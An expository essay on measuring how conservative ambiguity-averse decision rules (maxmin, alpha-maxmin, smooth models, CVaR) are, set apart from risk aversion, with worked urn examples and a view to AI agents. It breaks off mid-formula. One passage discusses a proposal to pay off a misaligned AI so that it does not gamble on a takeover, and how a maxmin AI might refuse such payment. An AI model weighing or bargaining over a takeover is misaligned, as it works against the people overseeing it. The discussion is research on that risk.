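# Measuring how conservative robust and worst-case decision rules are, apart from risk aversion

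## Risk, unknown probabilities and worst-case rules

Decision theorists distinguish uncertainty about outcomes from uncertainty about their probabilities. A gambler who bets on a fair coin faces risk, because she knows the probabilities but not which side will come up. An engineer deciding whether to launch a rocket of a new design doesn't know the probability of failure, and may have only a range that seems reasonable to her. Economists call her situation ambiguity, and other fields call it distributional or Knightian uncertainty. The last name is slightly misleading. Frank Knight, the economist who separated risk from uncertainty in 1921, thought that people form probability estimates even without an objective basis, as Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) point out in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*.

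An AI agent can deal with ambiguity by considering several probability models and planning for the worst one. It then does tolerably well if a bad model turns out to be true, but gives up expected value if not. The agent's conservatism is how far ambiguity lowers its valuations below those it would reach with its single best-guess model, with its attitude to risk held fixed. This is difficult to measure because ordinary risk aversion also lowers valuations, and we can't tell from a low valuation alone what caused it.

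### Ellsberg's two urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic demonstration that ambiguity needs separate treatment. He described choices in which many reasonable people do not want to follow Leonard Savage's axioms. Anyone who obeys those axioms chooses as if she assigned a single probability to each event and maximised expected utility.

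Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour, and the chooser knows nothing about the mix in the other. She names a colour, draws one ball from an urn of her choice, and wins $100 if the ball is that colour. People typically do not mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer to draw from the urn with the known mix.

Suppose such a person assigns probability q to drawing black from the unknown urn. She prefers the known urn when betting on black, so q must be less than 0.5. She also prefers it when betting on red, so 1 − q must be less than 0.5, which is impossible if q is also less than 0.5. Risk aversion can't explain her choices either. All the bets have the same two prizes, so an expected-utility maximiser takes the bet with the better chance of winning, however much or little she values $100 over nothing.

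Ellsberg offered this as a thought experiment. Researchers later tested it in the laboratory, at first mostly with students and then with business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives. Machina and Siniscalchi report the same overall tendency in these groups.

It is disputed whether this preference is rational. In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa objected to it with an argument that also applies to the two urns. If the chooser tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, her chance of winning from the unknown urn is exactly one half, whatever the mix, so by Raiffa's argument she has no reason to avoid that urn. K. R. W. Brewer replied in 1963 that the argument requires a chooser who is free to bet on either side. I think this condition matters a good deal outside gambling, because an agent that can attempt a task usually cannot bet on the task failing.

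### An action that pays 100 or nothing

Suppose an action pays 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. In the known version, the agent knows that the probability of success is 0.5. In the ambiguous version, the agent knows only that it is between 0.3 and 0.7, as when drawing from an urn of 100 balls of which at least 30 and at most 70 win.

The action's value to an agent depends on the agent's utility function u, which assigns a number to each payoff. If u is a straight line, the agent is risk-neutral and cares only about the average payoff. If u flattens out as payoffs grow, each further unit of payoff adds less utility, and the agent is risk-averse. Utilities have no natural unit, so it is easier to compare agents by the certainty equivalent, which is the sure payoff that an agent values as much as the uncertain action.

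The nominal model is the single best-guess probability model, here a success probability of 0.5. The ambiguity set C is the set of models over which a rule takes the worst case, here every success probability from 0.3 to 0.7. The worst-case model for an action is the model in C that gives that action its lowest value.

### The rules

Write EU(a, p) for the expected utility of action a under model p: multiply the utility of each payoff by the probability that p gives it, and add up. An expected-utility agent consults only the nominal model p₀:

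V(a) = EU(a, p₀)

If it is risk-neutral, it values both versions of the action at 50. The width of the range makes no difference to it.

The maxmin rule goes back to Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. Their explanation of Ellsberg's choices is that a person with too little information to settle on one model keeps a whole set, and judges each action by its lowest expected utility over that set:

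V(a) = min EU(a, p), over all p in C

A risk-neutral maxmin agent therefore values the ambiguous action at 0.3 × 100 = 30 and the known one at 50. The rule avoids Ellsberg's contradiction because the worst-case model changes with the action. When the agent considers a bet on black, it assumes the urn is short of black balls, and when it considers a bet on red, it assumes the urn is short of red ones. Even a probability range from 0.49 to 0.51 would make it prefer the known urn for both colours. The choice of urn therefore shows that an agent is averse to ambiguity, but gives almost no information about how averse it is.

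Gilboa and Schmeidler also identified which patterns of choice are equivalent to maxmin. Expected utility theory requires that mixing two options with the same third option, say by a coin toss, never reverses the preference between them. They require this only when the third option is constant, meaning that it gives the same prize or the same known lottery in every state. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that an agent indifferent between two actions finds a mixture of them at least as good as either. For example, tossing a coin to choose between the red bet and the black bet is valuable because it turns unknown odds into known ones. Together with standard conditions on ordering, continuity and monotonicity, these axioms hold exactly when the agent follows the maxmin rule for some u and some closed, convex C. C is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all options,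 so an observer who is sure that an agent follows the maxmin rule can in principle recover C from the agent's choices.

An agent's valuation of an ambiguous action may not reveal which rule the agent uses. Ellsberg suggested a rule that takes a weighted average of the expected utility under the agent's best estimate and the expected utility in the worst case. If these are 50 and 30, a risk-neutral agent who weights them equally values the action at 40. A pure maxmin agent whose set of probabilities runs only from 0.4 to 0.6 also values it at 40. Machina and Siniscalchi show that Ellsberg's rule is in effect maxmin over a smaller set.

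The alpha-maxmin rule gives some weight to the best case too:

V(a) = α × min EU(a, p) + (1 − α) × max EU(a, p), over all p in C

For a risk-neutral agent, the ambiguous action is worth 70 − 40α. Full pessimism (α = 1) gives 30 again, and full optimism (α = 0) gives 70. At α = 0.5 the agent values the action at 50 and appears indifferent to ambiguity. In some papers α is the weight on the best case instead, so published values are directly comparable only if they use the same convention.

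The optimistic term can explain why some people prefer unknown odds when the known odds are poor. Ellsberg also imagined two urns with balls of ten colours, one with ten balls of each colour and one with an unknown mix. He expected most people to avoid the unknown urn when nine of the colours win, but a significant number to prefer it when only one does, since a 10% chance is poor and the unknown chance might be better. Maxmin cannot produce the second choice. If C contains every possible mix, alpha-maxmin with linear utility values either bet on the unknown urn at 100(1 − α), compared with 90 and 10 for the known urn, so any α between 0.1 and 0.9 yields both choices.

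The drawback is that α and C are no longer separately identified, as Machina and Siniscalchi stress. For example, the value of 40 that came from Ellsberg's rule and from a narrower set also comes from α = 0.75 over the full range. An agent that perceives a lot of ambiguity and reacts mildly can be indistinguishable from one that perceives little and reacts strongly, so α alone is not a measure of conservatism.

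Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed the smooth model in 2005. Here the agent gives each model p a probability M(p) of being the right one, and passes each expected utility through a second function φ before averaging:

V(a) = sum of M(p) × φ(EU(a, p)), over all models p

If φ is linear, the agent averages its models and behaves like an expected-utility maximiser. If φ is concave, a model with a bad result counts for more than an equally likely model with a good one. For a risk-neutral agent that gives equal probability to success rates of 0.3 and 0.7, the certainty equivalent is about 47.9 with a square root for φ and 42 with the more sharply curved φ(z) = −1/z. Further curvature lowers it towards the maxmin value of 30. Machina and Siniscalchi question what φ measures. If one can bet directly on which model is right, for example when the urn can be opened and its contents counted,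 the agent may simply be more averse to risk from one source than from another.

Engineers and statisticians reached the worst-case rule by their own route. In distributionally robust optimisation, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey, a designer looks for the decision with the best expected result under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. Their formula minimises a loss; for gains it reads:

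choose a to maximise min E(payoff of a, under p), over all p in C

This is maxmin with payoffs in place of utilities, except that the designer chooses C. It is sometimes the set of all distributions with a given mean and variance, and often the set of all distributions within some distance r of a reference distribution, usually that of the historical data. If the distance is the difference in success probability and the reference is 0.5, the ambiguous action is worth 100 × (0.5 − r), and r = 0.2 reproduces the range from 0.3 to 0.7. When r = 0, C contains only the reference distribution (the nominal model).

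A related method, robust optimisation, ignores probabilities and guards against the worst outcome. It would value both versions of the action at 0. Kuhn and colleagues say this excessive caution is one reason researchers turned to sets of distributions. They also note that a large family of risk measures is equivalent to worst-case expectations, so one cannot tell from the formula alone whether a policy is cautious about risk or about ambiguity.

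### Several routes to 30

The same problem appears in the certainty equivalents. An agent that has no aversion to ambiguity, believes the success probability is 0.5 and has the utility function x^0.576 has the same certainty equivalent c for both versions of the action. It satisfies c^0.576 = 0.5 × 100^0.576, so c = 100 × 0.5^(1/0.576), or about 30.

With square-root utility, the certainty equivalent is 100 times the square of the success probability the agent uses. It is 25 for an agent that uses a probability of 0.5 and 9 for a maxmin agent that uses 0.3.

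| Agent | Known action (0.5) | Ambiguous action (0.3 to 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, belief 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Risk-neutral, maxmin | 50 | 30 |
| Utility x^0.576, belief 0.5 | about 30 | about 30 |
| Square-root utility, belief 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
| Square-root utility, maxmin | 25 | 9 |

An observer who learns only that an agent values the ambiguous action at 30 cannot tell the second row from the third. The agent's valuation of the known action distinguishes them, because the maxmin agent values it at its expected payoff and the risk-averse agent values it at less.

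The bottom row shows how large the error can get. Its agent values the ambiguous action 41 below the expected payoff of 50, but 25 of that is due to ordinary risk aversion and only 16 to ambiguity. The risk-neutral maxmin agent loses 20 to ambiguity, although both agents plan on the same worst case, a success probability of 0.3. Differences in payoff therefore still depend on the shape of the utility function, which is one reason experimenters often ask for a matching probability, the known chance of the same prize that an agent finds equally good.

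### Why developers want to know

Developers have begun to ask how cautious their agents should be, and the answer depends on whether they mean aversion to risk or to ambiguity. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a set of three papers funded by an OpenAI grant, considers how to elicit a user's risk attitudes and match an agent's to them, and what the agent's developers owe to others. If the user turns down a gamble because she distrusts the stated odds, an agent that copies her as risk-averse will be too timid when the odds are solid. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to be risk-averse in resources, so that a misaligned AI would prefer a modest payment to gambling on a takeover. The proposal concerns the curvature of utility, not ambiguity. Its example AI has the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w) over wealth w, values an even chance of 100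 at about 38, and so takes 40 for sure. A risk-neutral maxmin AI would also take 40 over the ambiguous action, which it values at 30, so a careless tester would classify it as risk-averse. But it would offer none of the intended protection. If it put its chance of a successful takeover anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, it would refuse any certain payment below 30% of the universe's resources. Forethought calculates that about $394 would buy off the example AI, even if that AI gave a takeover a 50% chance of success and put its chance of being paid at only 51%. Forethought calls for companies to measure their AIs' current risk aversion and for researchers to build a benchmark. It also suggests training on gambles where the AI sometimes has to estimate the probabilities itself, which is where the two kinds of caution are easiest to confuse.

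## When one rule counts as more conservative than another

Two agents can plan for the same worst case and still value an ambiguous action very differently because their utility functions differ. A ranking of agents by conservatism must first remove the effect of that difference. Ghirardato and Marinacci's *Ambiguity Made Precise* (working paper 1997, journal article 2002) gives a comparison that does this, and much later work starts from it.

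### Sure payoffs against uncertain actions

Their comparison copies one that the economist Menahem Yaari had used for risk aversion. Take any sure payoff x and any action f whose payoff depends on events of unknown probability. Agent 2 is more averse than agent 1 if two conditions hold for every such pair:

- whenever agent 1 finds x at least as good as f, so does agent 2;
- whenever agent 1 strictly prefers x to f, so does agent 2.

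This means agent 2's certainty equivalent for an action is never higher than agent 1's. The comparison uses sure payoffs as the benchmark because no agent could regard them as ambiguous.

On its own, this ranking mixes up ambiguity and risk. Suppose two people bet on an urn with an unknown mix of red and black, and both give each colour a probability of one half. One has the utility function u(x) = x and the other has the square root of x. The second person has lower certainty equivalents and so counts as more averse, although both ignore the ambiguity. Ghirardato and Marinacci therefore call this ranking "more uncertainty averse". They reserve "more ambiguity averse" for pairs of people who also have the same utility function, up to the choice of zero and unit.

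An experimenter can check that agents' utilities agree without offering any lottery with known odds. Suppose an agent holds a bet that pays 100 on success and 36 on failure. The experimenter raises the success payoff to 121 and asks how far the failure payoff can fall before the agent prefers the original bet. An agent with square-root utility that uses a success probability of 0.5 accepts a fall from 36 to 25. If the failure payoff starts at 25, it accepts a fall to 16. Each fall lowers the square root of the failure payoff by one, which offsets the increase of one in the square root of the success payoff. A risk-neutral agent with the same belief accepts a fall of 21 from either starting point. An agent with a different belief accepts larger or smaller falls, but they are still equal steps in its utility. The pattern of steps therefore shows the shape of the utility function whatever the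 agent believes about the event.

Maxmin agents don't need this test if the experimenter can also use lotteries with stated odds as the yardstick. The two conditions then force both agents to rank all lotteries the same way, so they have the same utility function.

Requiring equal utilities excludes many interesting pairs of agents. Ghirardato and Marinacci describe an extension that first elicits both utility functions and then compares the agents on payoffs of equal utility. In the earlier example, two maxmin agents, one risk-neutral and one with square-root utility, both used the range from 0.3 to 0.7. They lost 20 and 16 to ambiguity in money terms, but they are equally averse to ambiguity on the extended comparison. However, the experimenter has to know both utility functions in full.

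### Why the order comes down to set inclusion

For two maxmin agents with the same utility function, agent 2 is more ambiguity averse exactly when its ambiguity set contains agent 1's. Inclusion is enough because the lowest expected utility over a set cannot be higher than the lowest over one of its subsets.

To see that inclusion is also necessary, suppose agent 1's set contains a model q that agent 2's set lacks. Both sets are closed and convex, so a flat boundary separates q from agent 2's set. This boundary corresponds to an action whose expected utility is lower under q than under every model in agent 2's set. Because agent 1 takes q into account, agent 1 values this action less than agent 2 does, so agent 2 can't be the more averse of the two.

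An agent with the range 0.3 to 0.7 is therefore more ambiguity averse than one with the range 0.4 to 0.6. The first agent values a bet that pays 100 on success at 30, and values a bet that pays 100 on failure the same. The second agent values each bet at 40.

Often neither set contains the other, and then the order gives no ranking. Compare two risk-neutral maxmin agents with the ranges 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.7:

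| Bet paying 100 | Range 0.3 to 0.5 | Range 0.4 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| On success | 30 | 40 |
| On failure | 50 | 30 |

The agent with the narrower range is more cautious about betting on success but less cautious about betting on failure. Further testing won't settle which agent is more conservative overall. We could choose to rank them by the width of their ranges, but that ranking would sometimes be misleading. For example, if the agents can attempt a task but can't bet on failing it, only the first row of the table applies, and there the agent with the narrower range gives the lower valuation.

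Part of the trouble is that the two ranges have different centres, so the agents disagree about the odds as well as about how much error to allow for. If a designer keeps the nominal model and the distance measure fixed and increases only the radius, the sets are nested and can all be ranked. Agents with different nominal models generally can't be ranked.

Two agents can agree on every bet and still not be equally conservative. In a three-state example from Ghirardato and Marinacci, the first agent's set consists of P = (½, 0, ½), Q = (0, 1, 0) and all mixtures of the two. The second agent's set also includes R = (½, ½, 0) and its mixtures with the others. Every event has the same lowest probability in both sets, so the agents value all two-outcome bets identically. But an action that pays 0, 50 and 100 in the three states has an expected payoff of 50 under P and Q and 25 under R. If both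 agents are risk-neutral, the first values it at 50 and the second at 25. An evaluation made up only of pass-or-fail tasks would not detect this kind of difference.

### From a comparison to a classification

So far we can say that one agent is more ambiguity averse than another, but not that an agent is ambiguity averse. The theory of risk aversion solves the same problem by treating the maximiser of expected payoff as neutral and calling anyone more averse than that agent risk-averse. Ghirardato and Marinacci treat expected-utility agents as neutral. They call an agent ambiguity averse if it is more ambiguity averse than some expected-utility agent with the same utility function. That expected-utility agent may hold any single probability model. An agent is ambiguity loving if some expected-utility agent is more ambiguity averse than it is. For a very broad class of rules, only expected-utility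 agents are both ambiguity averse and ambiguity loving, and therefore neutral.

Every maxmin agent is ambiguity averse under this definition, and the models that can serve as its benchmark are exactly the members of its ambiguity set. The definition does not determine the size of the aversion. Suppose a risk-neutral agent's ambiguity set puts the probability of success between 0.3 and 0.7. Against a benchmark of 0.5, the agent undervalues a bet that pays 100 on success by 20, and the opposite bet by 20. Against a benchmark of 0.6, the amounts are 30 and 10. The two always add up to 40, which is the width of the range times the prize. An analyst can therefore infer the total from the agent's choices, but the split between the two bets depends on which nominal model the analyst picks as the benchmark.

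### Schmeidler's and Epstein's alternatives

David Schmeidler had proposed a different definition in 1989. It requires a lottery between two actions to be at least as good as the worse of them, as the axioms for maxmin also do. He applied it to agents that use a capacity v, which gives each event A a weight v(A). The weights need not add up as probabilities do, and a risk-neutral agent values a bet on A at v(A) times the prize. These agents satisfy his definition exactly when the capacity is convex, which means that v(A or B) + v(A and B) is at least v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B.

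Epstein (1999), in *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, argues that convexity has little to do with ambiguity aversion when people choose between ordinary bets. His examples use another of Ellsberg's urns, with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. The table shows how much two risk-neutral agents value bets with a prize of 24, and how each definition classifies the agents.

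| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 8 |
| Blue, or green | 4 each | 7 each |
| Blue or green together | 8 | 13 |
| Red or blue, or red or green | 12 each | 12 each |
| Schmeidler | averse | not averse |
| Ghirardato and Marinacci | averse | averse |
| Epstein | not averse | averse |

Agent Y makes the choices Ellsberg expected. It prefers betting on red to betting on blue, and betting on the known 60 balls to betting on red-or-blue. But its capacity isn't convex. It values a coin toss between the red bet and the blue bet at only 6, less than either bet alone, which Schmeidler's definition rules out.

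Agent X has a convex capacity but prefers the ambiguous bet both times. It values bets as a maxmin agent would if it let the probability of red lie anywhere between 1/12 and 2/3, although the urn is known to be one third red. Ghirardato and Marinacci reply that such an agent doesn't treat red as unambiguous. Its values for betting on red and against red add up to 10, but they would add up to 24 if it regarded the odds of red as settled. An ambiguity-averse agent of this type that did regard those odds as settled could not prefer the ambiguous bets.

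The dispute is over who decides which events are ambiguous. In Epstein's definition, the analyst decides in advance, and the benchmark is now actions that depend only on unambiguous events, instead of sure payoffs. The definition also allows a wider range of neutral agents, who must assign a probability to every event and judge actions only by the resulting distribution of payoffs, but need not maximise expected utility.

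The choice between Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition and Epstein's matters for people who underweight known probabilities. Suppose a risk-neutral agent values a bet on either colour from an urn with unknown proportions of red and black balls at a quarter of the prize. Under Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition, this low value counts as ambiguity aversion. But if the agent also values a bet on a fair coin at a quarter of the prize, ambiguity doesn't explain the low value, and under Epstein's definition it need not count as ambiguity aversion. Ghirardato and Marinacci concede this and suggest that some readers may prefer a name such as "chance aversion" for what they measure.

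Ghirardato and Marinacci object that Epstein's definition needs a rich supply of events that everyone accepts as unambiguous. If only sure payoffs qualify, it counts too much behaviour as neutral. They imagine an agent facing two urns of 100 balls, one with at least 40 of each colour and the other with at least 10. The agent values each bet at the lowest probability consistent with this information, yet would still count as neutral if only sure payoffs were unambiguous. Epstein's stricter standard is practical for an experimenter who can offer lotteries with stated odds, because these provide plenty of unambiguous events, but usually not for someone who only has records of past decisions.

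### Hara's local measure

The basic order also can't rank two agents with different utility functions. Hara (2023), in *Arrow-Pratt-Type Measure of Ambiguity Aversion*, illustrates this with two Japanese investors who each have 10 million yen. They see no ambiguity in a Japanese stock but some in an American one. The first investor puts 2 million into the Japanese stock and 1 million into the American one, and the second puts 4 million into each. The first looks more averse to ambiguity, because she favours the familiar stock. She also looks more risk-averse, because she holds far less stock overall, so the basic order can't compare them.

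Hara's solution is modelled on the standard measure of risk aversion by Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, −u″(x)/u′(x), which is the curvature of the utility function relative to its slope. For a small gamble with an average payoff of zero, the risk premium (what an agent would pay to get rid of the gamble) is about half the variance times this measure. Hara adds an ambiguity premium, which is what the agent would pay to be assured that its benchmark probabilities are correct. The measure H is the limit of their ratio as the gamble shrinks:

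H = ambiguity premium / risk premium

An expected-utility agent has H = 0. If H = 1, ambiguity lowers an option's value to the agent as much as risk does. H is a pure number, so it allows comparisons between agents with different utility functions and between rules of different forms.

For the smooth model, in which an agent has probabilities over models and a separate function for its attitude to them, H splits into two factors:

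H = (A/R − 1) × (variance between models / total variance)

R is the agent's Arrow–Pratt aversion to ordinary risk, and A is the corresponding aversion to variation in certainty equivalents across models. The first factor depends on attitude, while the second depends on perceived ambiguity because it is the share of the payoff's variance that comes from not knowing the right model. Suppose an agent gives equal probability to success rates of 0.3 and 0.7. The variance between models is 0.04 and the total variance is 0.25, so the share is 0.16. If A is three times R, H is 0.32, and for small stakes the agent would pay about a third as much to remove the ambiguity as to remove the risk.

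Hara works out what this implies for investors by assuming constant risk attitudes and two stocks with normally distributed returns, equal average returns and variances, and a correlation of one half. Only the foreign stock's average return is ambiguous. The foreign stock then makes up 1/(2(1 + H)) of the stock portfolio, which gives H = 0.5 for the first Japanese investor and H = 0 for the second. American investors in the data Hara cites held only 8% of their stocks abroad, which implies H = 5.25. Hara notes that such a high figure may partly reflect transaction costs or incomplete markets, and suggests comparing it with values from laboratory experiments.

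A serious limitation of the measure for worst-case rules is that it is zero on bets for any maxmin or alpha-maxmin agent, however wide its ambiguity set. This is because H measures how caution grows with the stakes. A maxmin agent with the range 0.3 to 0.7 treats a bet on success as a lottery with a 30% chance of winning, whatever the prize. For a smooth agent, the equivalent chance is close to the agent's benchmark probability when the prize is small and falls gradually as the prize grows. Suppose a risk-neutral agent gives equal probability to 0.3 and 0.7 and has the attitude function φ(z) = −e^(−0.1z). It values the bet the same as a lottery with a known 48% chance of the same prize when the prize is 10, 41% when it is 50 and 33% when it is 200.

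To extend the measure to rules with this kind of jump, Hara uses the model that is worst for the gamble in question as the benchmark. That benchmark already includes the jump from 0.5 to 0.3, so the measure leaves it out, even though the jump is the main thing to measure for agents that plan on a worst case. A reading of zero on a bet is therefore evidence that an agent ignores ambiguity only if we already know that its rule is smooth. H is also undefined for risk-neutral agents, because their risk premium is zero.

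### Perceived ambiguity and attitude

A large set can also mean either that the agent sees a lot of ambiguity or that it reacts strongly to a little, and set inclusion doesn't separate the two. In the earlier example, an agent with α = 0.75 and the range 0.3 to 0.7 valued a bet on success just as a plain maxmin agent with the range 0.4 to 0.6 did. Both agents give success a weight of 0.4 when they bet on success, and failure a weight of 0.4 when they bet on failure. If they have the same utility function, they agree on every action whose payoff depends only on success or failure, so such bets can't distinguish them.

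More generally, if the range extends a distance r on either side of its centre and α is at least one half, the agent behaves on these bets like a maxmin agent whose range extends only (2α − 1) × r on either side. A measured distance of 0.1 may come from α = 1 with r = 0.1, from α = 0.75 with r = 0.2, or from α = 0.625 with r = 0.4. In the last case the agent thinks the probability could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9 but puts a weight of only 0.625 on the worst case. With three or more events the rules can imply different choices, and experimenters use these differences to identify attitude.

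The distinction matters when the agents' information changes. Suppose both agents learn that the success probability is certainly between 0.4 and 0.6. If the alpha-maxmin agent adopts this range and keeps its α, its value for a bet of 100 on success rises from 40 to 45. The maxmin agent was already using this range, so its value stays at 40. Someone who had measured both agents only before the news would have expected them to behave the same way after it.

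One way to separate perception from attitude is to represent perception by a second-order belief, a probability distribution over models, as the smooth model does. The other starts from a set of models fixed by the information given to the agent. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, describe a version that Gajdos and colleagues published in 2008. The given set represents perceived ambiguity, and the agent takes the worst case over another set derived from it. How far the agent shrinks the given set expresses its attitude. If an urn is known to contain between 30 and 70 winning balls out of 100, an agent that considers only winning probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 has kept half of the given range and is less averse than one that keeps all of it. The approach is practical when an experimenter controls what the agent is told.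 However, it assumes that the agent believes this information, and an agent that suspects the urn is rigged will look more averse than it is.

### Van Oosten and Wang's four properties

Van Oosten and Wang use second-order beliefs and ask what a well-behaved valuation should look like if the agent's attitude to risk isn't necessarily expected utility. They describe the attitude to risk by a statistic, a formula that turns a known distribution of payoffs into a single value. The valuation then has three ingredients: the statistic, the second-order belief and a parameter for ambiguity attitude. Restated for gains, they require the following:

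- **Pure-risk consistency.** If the agent is certain of one model, it applies its statistic to that model, whatever its ambiguity attitude.
- **Predictive ambiguity neutrality.** An ambiguity-neutral agent applies its statistic to the average of its models, weighted by its belief. This average is called the predictive model.
- **Attitude monotonicity.** With beliefs unchanged, a more ambiguity-averse attitude never raises a valuation.
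- **Strong ambiguity aversion.** With attitude unchanged, a more dispersed belief never raises a valuation.

One belief is "more dispersed" than another if it gives at least as high an average to every continuous convex function of the model, which implies that both beliefs have the same predictive model. For example, if an agent starts with a uniform belief about a success probability and then sees five successes and five failures, its predictive probability of success is still 0.5, but its belief is less dispersed.

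Together, the properties provide the nominal model that set inclusion lacks. The agent's conservatism about an action is the action's value under the predictive model minus its actual value, where both values use the same statistic. Attitude monotonicity ensures that this difference is never negative.

The smooth model has all four properties when the statistic is expected utility, but not when it is expected shortfall, the standard measure of market risk in banking regulation. For gains, expected shortfall is the average payoff in the worst cases, say the worst 60%. In the earlier example, an action pays 100 or nothing. If the agent is sure that the success probability is 0.5, the worst 60% of cases consist of all the failures (50%) and some of the successes (10%), with an average payoff of about 17. If the agent instead gives equal probability to 0.3 and 0.7, the expected shortfall is 0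 at 0.3, where the worst 60% are all failures, and 50 at 0.7. The average is 25, so the agent values the action more after becoming less certain about the odds. With a belief spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average rises to 30.

This happens because the favourable model keeps its full weight of one half when the agent evaluates each model separately and then averages. In the example with 0.3 and 0.7, it supplies the whole of the 25. If the cases from both models were pooled first, most of the worst 60% would come from the unfavourable model. Van Oosten and Wang prove that more dispersed beliefs never lower the average for any action, which is the reverse of what strong ambiguity aversion requires. They point out that a bank allowed to calculate its capital this way would have an incentive to adopt highly dispersed beliefs, because they would lower the capital it has to hold. They also show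 that, if an agent averages over models as the smooth model does, only expected utility always agrees with applying the same statistic to a single model.

### The ambiguity iron

They fix this by turning the belief into an ambiguity set and then taking the statistic's worst-case value over that set. They call the first step an ambiguity iron. It takes a second-order belief and an attitude and returns a set of models, subject to four conditions that mirror the properties above. Certainty about a model gives a set containing only that model, and a neutral attitude gives a set containing only the predictive model. A more averse attitude or a more dispersed belief gives a set that contains the old one. The worst-case value then has all four properties for any statistic, because enlarging a set can't raise the minimum over it.

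Van Oosten and Wang build such sets by letting the agent reweight its belief within limits. In the simplest version, a parameter β (0 ≤ β < 1) sets the attitude, and the reweighting may multiply the probability of any group of models by at most 1/(1 − β). Each permitted reweighting gives an average model, and these averages form the ambiguity set. For a success probability, the set runs from the average over the least favourable fraction 1 − β of the belief to the average over the most favourable fraction 1 − β.

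With a uniform belief and β = 0.4, the least favourable 60% of the belief runs from 0 to 0.6 and averages 0.3. The most favourable 60% runs from 0.4 to 1 and averages 0.7, which gives the familiar range from 0.3 to 0.7. After five successes and five failures, the same β gives a range from about 0.41 to 0.59. The agent now values a bet of 100 on success at 41 instead of 30 because it has learned from the outcomes, while its attitude has stayed the same.

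The set also corrects how expected shortfall responds to dispersed beliefs. For the agent that gives equal probability to 0.3 and 0.7, even a mild β of 0.1 gives a range from about 0.48 to 0.52. The worst-case expected shortfall over this range is about 13, below the 17 of an agent certain of 0.5. Averaging over models gave 25.

A set of fixed radius around the nominal model, as in much of distributionally robust optimisation, generally fails the condition on certainty because it stays wide even if the agent has no doubt about its model. Van Oosten and Wang explain that such sets can also protect against the possibility that none of the agent's models is right. A policy's radius may therefore reflect a worry that isn't part of the agent's second-order belief.

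The construction separates perception from attitude in theory, but an observer can't recover both from bets. A range from 0.3 to 0.7 can come from a uniform belief with β = 0.4 or from a belief split equally between 0.3 and 0.7 with β = 0.5. An observer who learns only the range can't tell these two agents apart. She needs separate evidence about the belief, such as the data the agent updated on.

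Portfolio choices raise the same difficulty. In one of Van Oosten and Wang's simulations, two assets have the same predictive distribution but only one is ambiguous. An agent that minimises worst-case expected shortfall splits its money equally at β = 0 and moves towards the unambiguous asset as β rises. When both assets are about equally ambiguous, the agent stays close to an equal split even at high β. An equal split is therefore weak evidence of ambiguity neutrality unless the observer knows that the agent regards one asset as more ambiguous.

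## Separating caution about probabilities from risk aversion

The measures so far take an agent's attitude to risk as given, but in practice an observer has to infer it, often from the same choices used to measure conservatism. In the earlier example, an agent with a power utility function and a risk-neutral maxmin agent both assigned a value of 30 to an action that pays 100 or nothing. Questions with other payoffs would distinguish those two agents, but another kind of risk aversion gives the same valuations as maxmin whatever the payoffs.

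### The worst 71.4% of outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is another name for expected shortfall, the average payoff over the worst fraction t of outcomes. The known action pays 100 or 0 with equal probability. If t is 5/7, or 71.4%, the worst outcomes include all the failures, which make up 50 percentage points, and 21.4 points of successes. Their average payoff is 100 × 21.4/71.4, which is 30.

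Now suppose the agent is risk-neutral but distrusts the even odds. It thinks any outcome could be up to 1.4 times as likely as the nominal model implies, so success and failure can each have a probability of at most 0.7. The ambiguity set for the probability of success is therefore the range from 0.3 to 0.7. Maxmin uses the worst case, a 0.3 probability of success, and so also values the ambiguous action at 30.

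The factor 1.4 is 1/t, and the match is general:

average over the worst fraction t under p₀ = min E(payoff, under q), over all q with q(x) ≤ p₀(x)/t for every outcome x

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) states the result in this form. It holds because the q with the lowest expected payoff puts as much probability as the cap allows on the worst outcome, then on the second worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. The cap is 1/t times each outcome's nominal probability, so the total reaches one after the worst fraction t of the nominal probability. Better outcomes get zero probability, so the expected payoff under q is the average over that worst fraction.

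Any range from 0.5 − r to 0.5 + r has a counterpart of this kind, with t = 0.5/(0.5 + r). The table compares how the maxmin agent values the ambiguous action with how three risk-averse agents value the known one. All four agents assign the same value for the first pair of payoffs.

| Agent | 100 or 0 | 1,000 or 0 | 200 or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral maxmin, range 0.3 to 0.7 | 30 | 300 | 130 |
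| CVaR with t = 71.4%, belief 0.5 | 30 | 300 | 130 |
| Utility x^0.576, belief 0.5 | 30 | 300 | 146 |
| Utility −e^(−0.018x), belief 0.5 | 30 | 39 | 130 |

Raising the stakes distinguishes the agent with exponential utility from the maxmin agent, and adding a sure 100 to the payoffs distinguishes the agent with power utility. No change of payoffs can distinguish the CVaR agent, because it uses the same valuation formula as the maxmin agent.

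The ambiguity iron in the previous section applied the same arithmetic to models instead of to the outcomes within a single model. The two kinds of caution differ in whether the agent gives extra weight to bad models or to bad outcomes, and the agent's valuation of one bet doesn't show which.

### Exponential utility and a penalty on distant models

A second match replaces the cap with a penalty. It uses relative entropy, or KL divergence, to measure how far a model q is from the nominal model p₀. KL(q, p₀) is the sum of q(x) × ln(q(x)/p₀(x)) over all outcomes. It is zero when the models are the same and grows as they move apart. For an agent with the utility function −e^(−kx), the certainty equivalent satisfies

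−(1/k) × ln E(e^(−kx), under p₀) = min [E(payoff, under q) + (1/k) × KL(q, p₀)], over all q

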